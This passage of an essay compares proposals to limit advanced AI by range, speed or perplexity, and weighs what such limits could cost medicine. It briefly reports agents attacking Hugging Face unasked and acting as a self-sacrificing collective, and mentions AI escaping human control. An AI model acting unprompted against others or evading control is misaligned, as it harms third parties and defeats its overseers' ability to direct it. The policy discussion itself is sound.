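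Suleyman's main example is a diagnostic system that Microsoft tested on the case challenges in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which involve diagnosing a patient from a list of symptoms. The system got 85% right. He writes that doctors get about 20% right at most and order many more expensive tests.

Another of his examples, an AI companion that helps everyone learn, work and cope with daily life, fits the plan less well, because it is hard to see how it could specialise in one field. He also assumes that narrow systems are easier to control, which is plausible, but he doesn't demonstrate it in the essay. His main reason for keeping systems narrow is that nobody he has met can say how to contain one that keeps getting smarter. A convincing answer would remove that reason, though he would presumably still want people to stay in charge.

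### A limit on speed

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, would let developers keep training more capable models, but more slowly. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026): AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He proposed giving outside evaluators permanent access to AI companies, then having companies in democracies agree on common limits, and finally seeking agreements with authoritarian governments.

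A slowdown helps only if people use the extra time well. Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. He argues that an extra year or two of alignment research could now greatly reduce the risk.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called for legislation that would include a speed limit on AI that improves AI. According to The Straits Times, Amodei recommends that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, which it may lengthen.

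Suppose each model helps developers build the next in half the time, so that successive generations take 120 days, 60 days, 30 days and so on. These times add up to less than 240 days however many generations there are, so on paper progress becomes unlimited within a year. If every model has to wait 14 days before it helps with the next, a year has room for at most 26 generations. A 60-day wait allows at most six, and a 90-day wait at most four. Anthropic's limit would therefore prevent a runaway process in theory, but 26 generations in a year would still be extremely fast.

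Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers Amodei's plan too weak, partly because he doubts that the proposed tests and audits would have any force. Amodei rejects a pause because he thinks authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, values the benefits of AI, and believes companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this. Zvi replies that Amodei doesn't explain how he would find out that this belief was wrong. He also wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant party, because the answer would show how much of Amodei's objection is about rivals.

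The plan also needs governments to cooperate. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance. The White House has since agreed with China on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed.

### A limit without a human yardstick

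Developers can't compare a system with people until they have built it, which makes human performance an awkward basis for a ban. *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026) describes an alternative from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. He wants companies to agree on limits based partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, and not to cross them until they can understand and monitor AI well enough. For a text of *n* tokens (words or pieces of words),

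$$\text{log-perplexity} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i$$

where *p* with the subscript *i* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower values mean better predictions. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* gives OpenAI's results on a fixed sample of its own code: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for models that began to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, the typical probability of the right token rose from 37% to 47%.

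This number can fall without a model matching human performance. But companies split text into tokens differently, which makes their scores hard to compare, and the measure may miss what a model gains from later training. Somebody also has to decide which values are dangerous. OpenAI explains its own values by what models at each level could do, such as solving problems that mathematicians had not solved.

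### Why stopping at human level isn't a safeguard

If developers simply aimed for human level and stopped there, they would achieve little of what these proposals are for:

| Proposal | What it would limit | Would stopping at human level do the same? |
|---|---|---|
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | Range of abilities above human level | Yes, but it would also rule out superhuman tools that signatories want |
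| Suleyman | Range and autonomy | No, it would allow an autonomous generalist and forbid his diagnostic system |
| Amodei | Speed | No, developers could still reach human level too fast to make systems safe |
| Pachocki | Predictive ability, until monitoring improves | Only by chance, because the limit might fall above or below human level |

A human-level system could also be dangerous. People of ordinary intelligence can do great harm, and a company can run thousands of copies of a program at once. In Amodei's account of the Hugging Face attack, the agents were alarming because they acted as a devoted collective and sacrificed themselves for the group. He doesn't claim that any of them was better at hacking than the best humans. Chess programs, by contrast, have played better than any human for decades without endangering people.

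### What a limit could cost

Medicine gives the clearest reason to go beyond human ability. In Suleyman's example, a system that only matched the doctors would get about four in five cases wrong. Many diseases have no known cure, so matching the best doctor would not cure the patient. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. The hope of discoveries beyond human knowledge also motivates ventures such as Ineffable Intelligence.

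Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, a policy research group, agree that slowing AI could delay cures and should not be done lightly. They still want the US government to prepare for a slowdown, with measures that would do little damage if the risks proved overblown. They would favour going further if companies came close to automating AI research and doing so looked very dangerous.

Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, answers that a slowdown would leave existing models in use, and that these could already transform science and medicine. This is a good reply for diagnosis, where hospitals could adopt existing systems, but it is less convincing for diseases that current models can't help cure, and nobody yet knows how many of those there are.

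Whether slowing AI development saves lives depends on how many lives more advanced AI would save and how much the delay would reduce the risk of catastrophe. Suppose more advanced AI would save 10 million lives a year, about one in 800 of the world's 8 billion people, and a slowdown delays it by one year. If the delay lowers the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by more than one in 800, it saves more lives than it loses on average. If the delay doesn't lower the risk, because researchers waste the time or a careless rival catches up, the 10 million lives are lost with no benefit. These numbers are invented, and the calculation leaves out future generations, but an opponent of delay has to argue either that the benefits of AI are much larger than this or that the delay would improve safety very little.

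Signatories of the statement hope to avoid the choice by building specialised tools. AlphaFold shows that this can work for a well-defined problem. Running a research programme, from reading the literature to planning experiments, may require a much broader system. The case for specialised tools would be stronger if they kept producing cures on their own, and weaker if general systems found cures that specialised tools with similar resources had missed.

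### Objections to the word "superhuman"

The philosopher Vallor, in *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, objects to the race on different grounds. Bengio defines superhuman AI as AI that outperforms people on a vast array of tasks. Vallor replies that this definition reduces a person to a versatile machine for completing tasks, and leaves out consciousness, empathy and moral judgement. She notes that nobody calls a cheetah superhuman for running faster than we do. She makes the same complaint about OpenAI's definition of AGI, which counts only economically valuable work and so excludes activities such as playing with your child.

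Much of this dispute is about human likeness and human-level performance. Vallor takes "superhuman" to mean like a person but more so, while Bengio uses it only for performance. His warning depends only on performance, because a system could escape human control whether or not it felt anything. Vallor accepts that powerful, unreliable AI is dangerous and needs governing. She also wants AI to analyse climate and genetics, where it would have to do things people can't, so she isn't asking for machines to stay at a human level.

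Her larger worry is that people who hear machines called superhuman will come to value themselves and others by their output. She bases this on arguments she has had at conferences and online, not on a study, so evidence that the word has no such effect would weaken her case. If a machine turned out to be conscious, she would have less reason to reject the word "superhuman" for it, but she could still object to measuring people by what they produce.

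In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2024) argue more generally that definitions of AGI contain choices about what is valuable, which their proponents present as technical matters. They want more people to take part in making these choices. Under OpenAI's definition, for example, caring for a relative counts if a nurse does it for pay but not if a daughter does it for free. The criticism also applies to definitions without a human reference, because somebody has to choose the reference machine for Legg and Hutter's formula and the useful tasks for SAI. Letting the people affected make these choices openly would meet much of the objection. The demand for public buy-in in the *Statement on Superintelligence* would meet it only partly, because the public could refuse one target but would have no say in choosing another.
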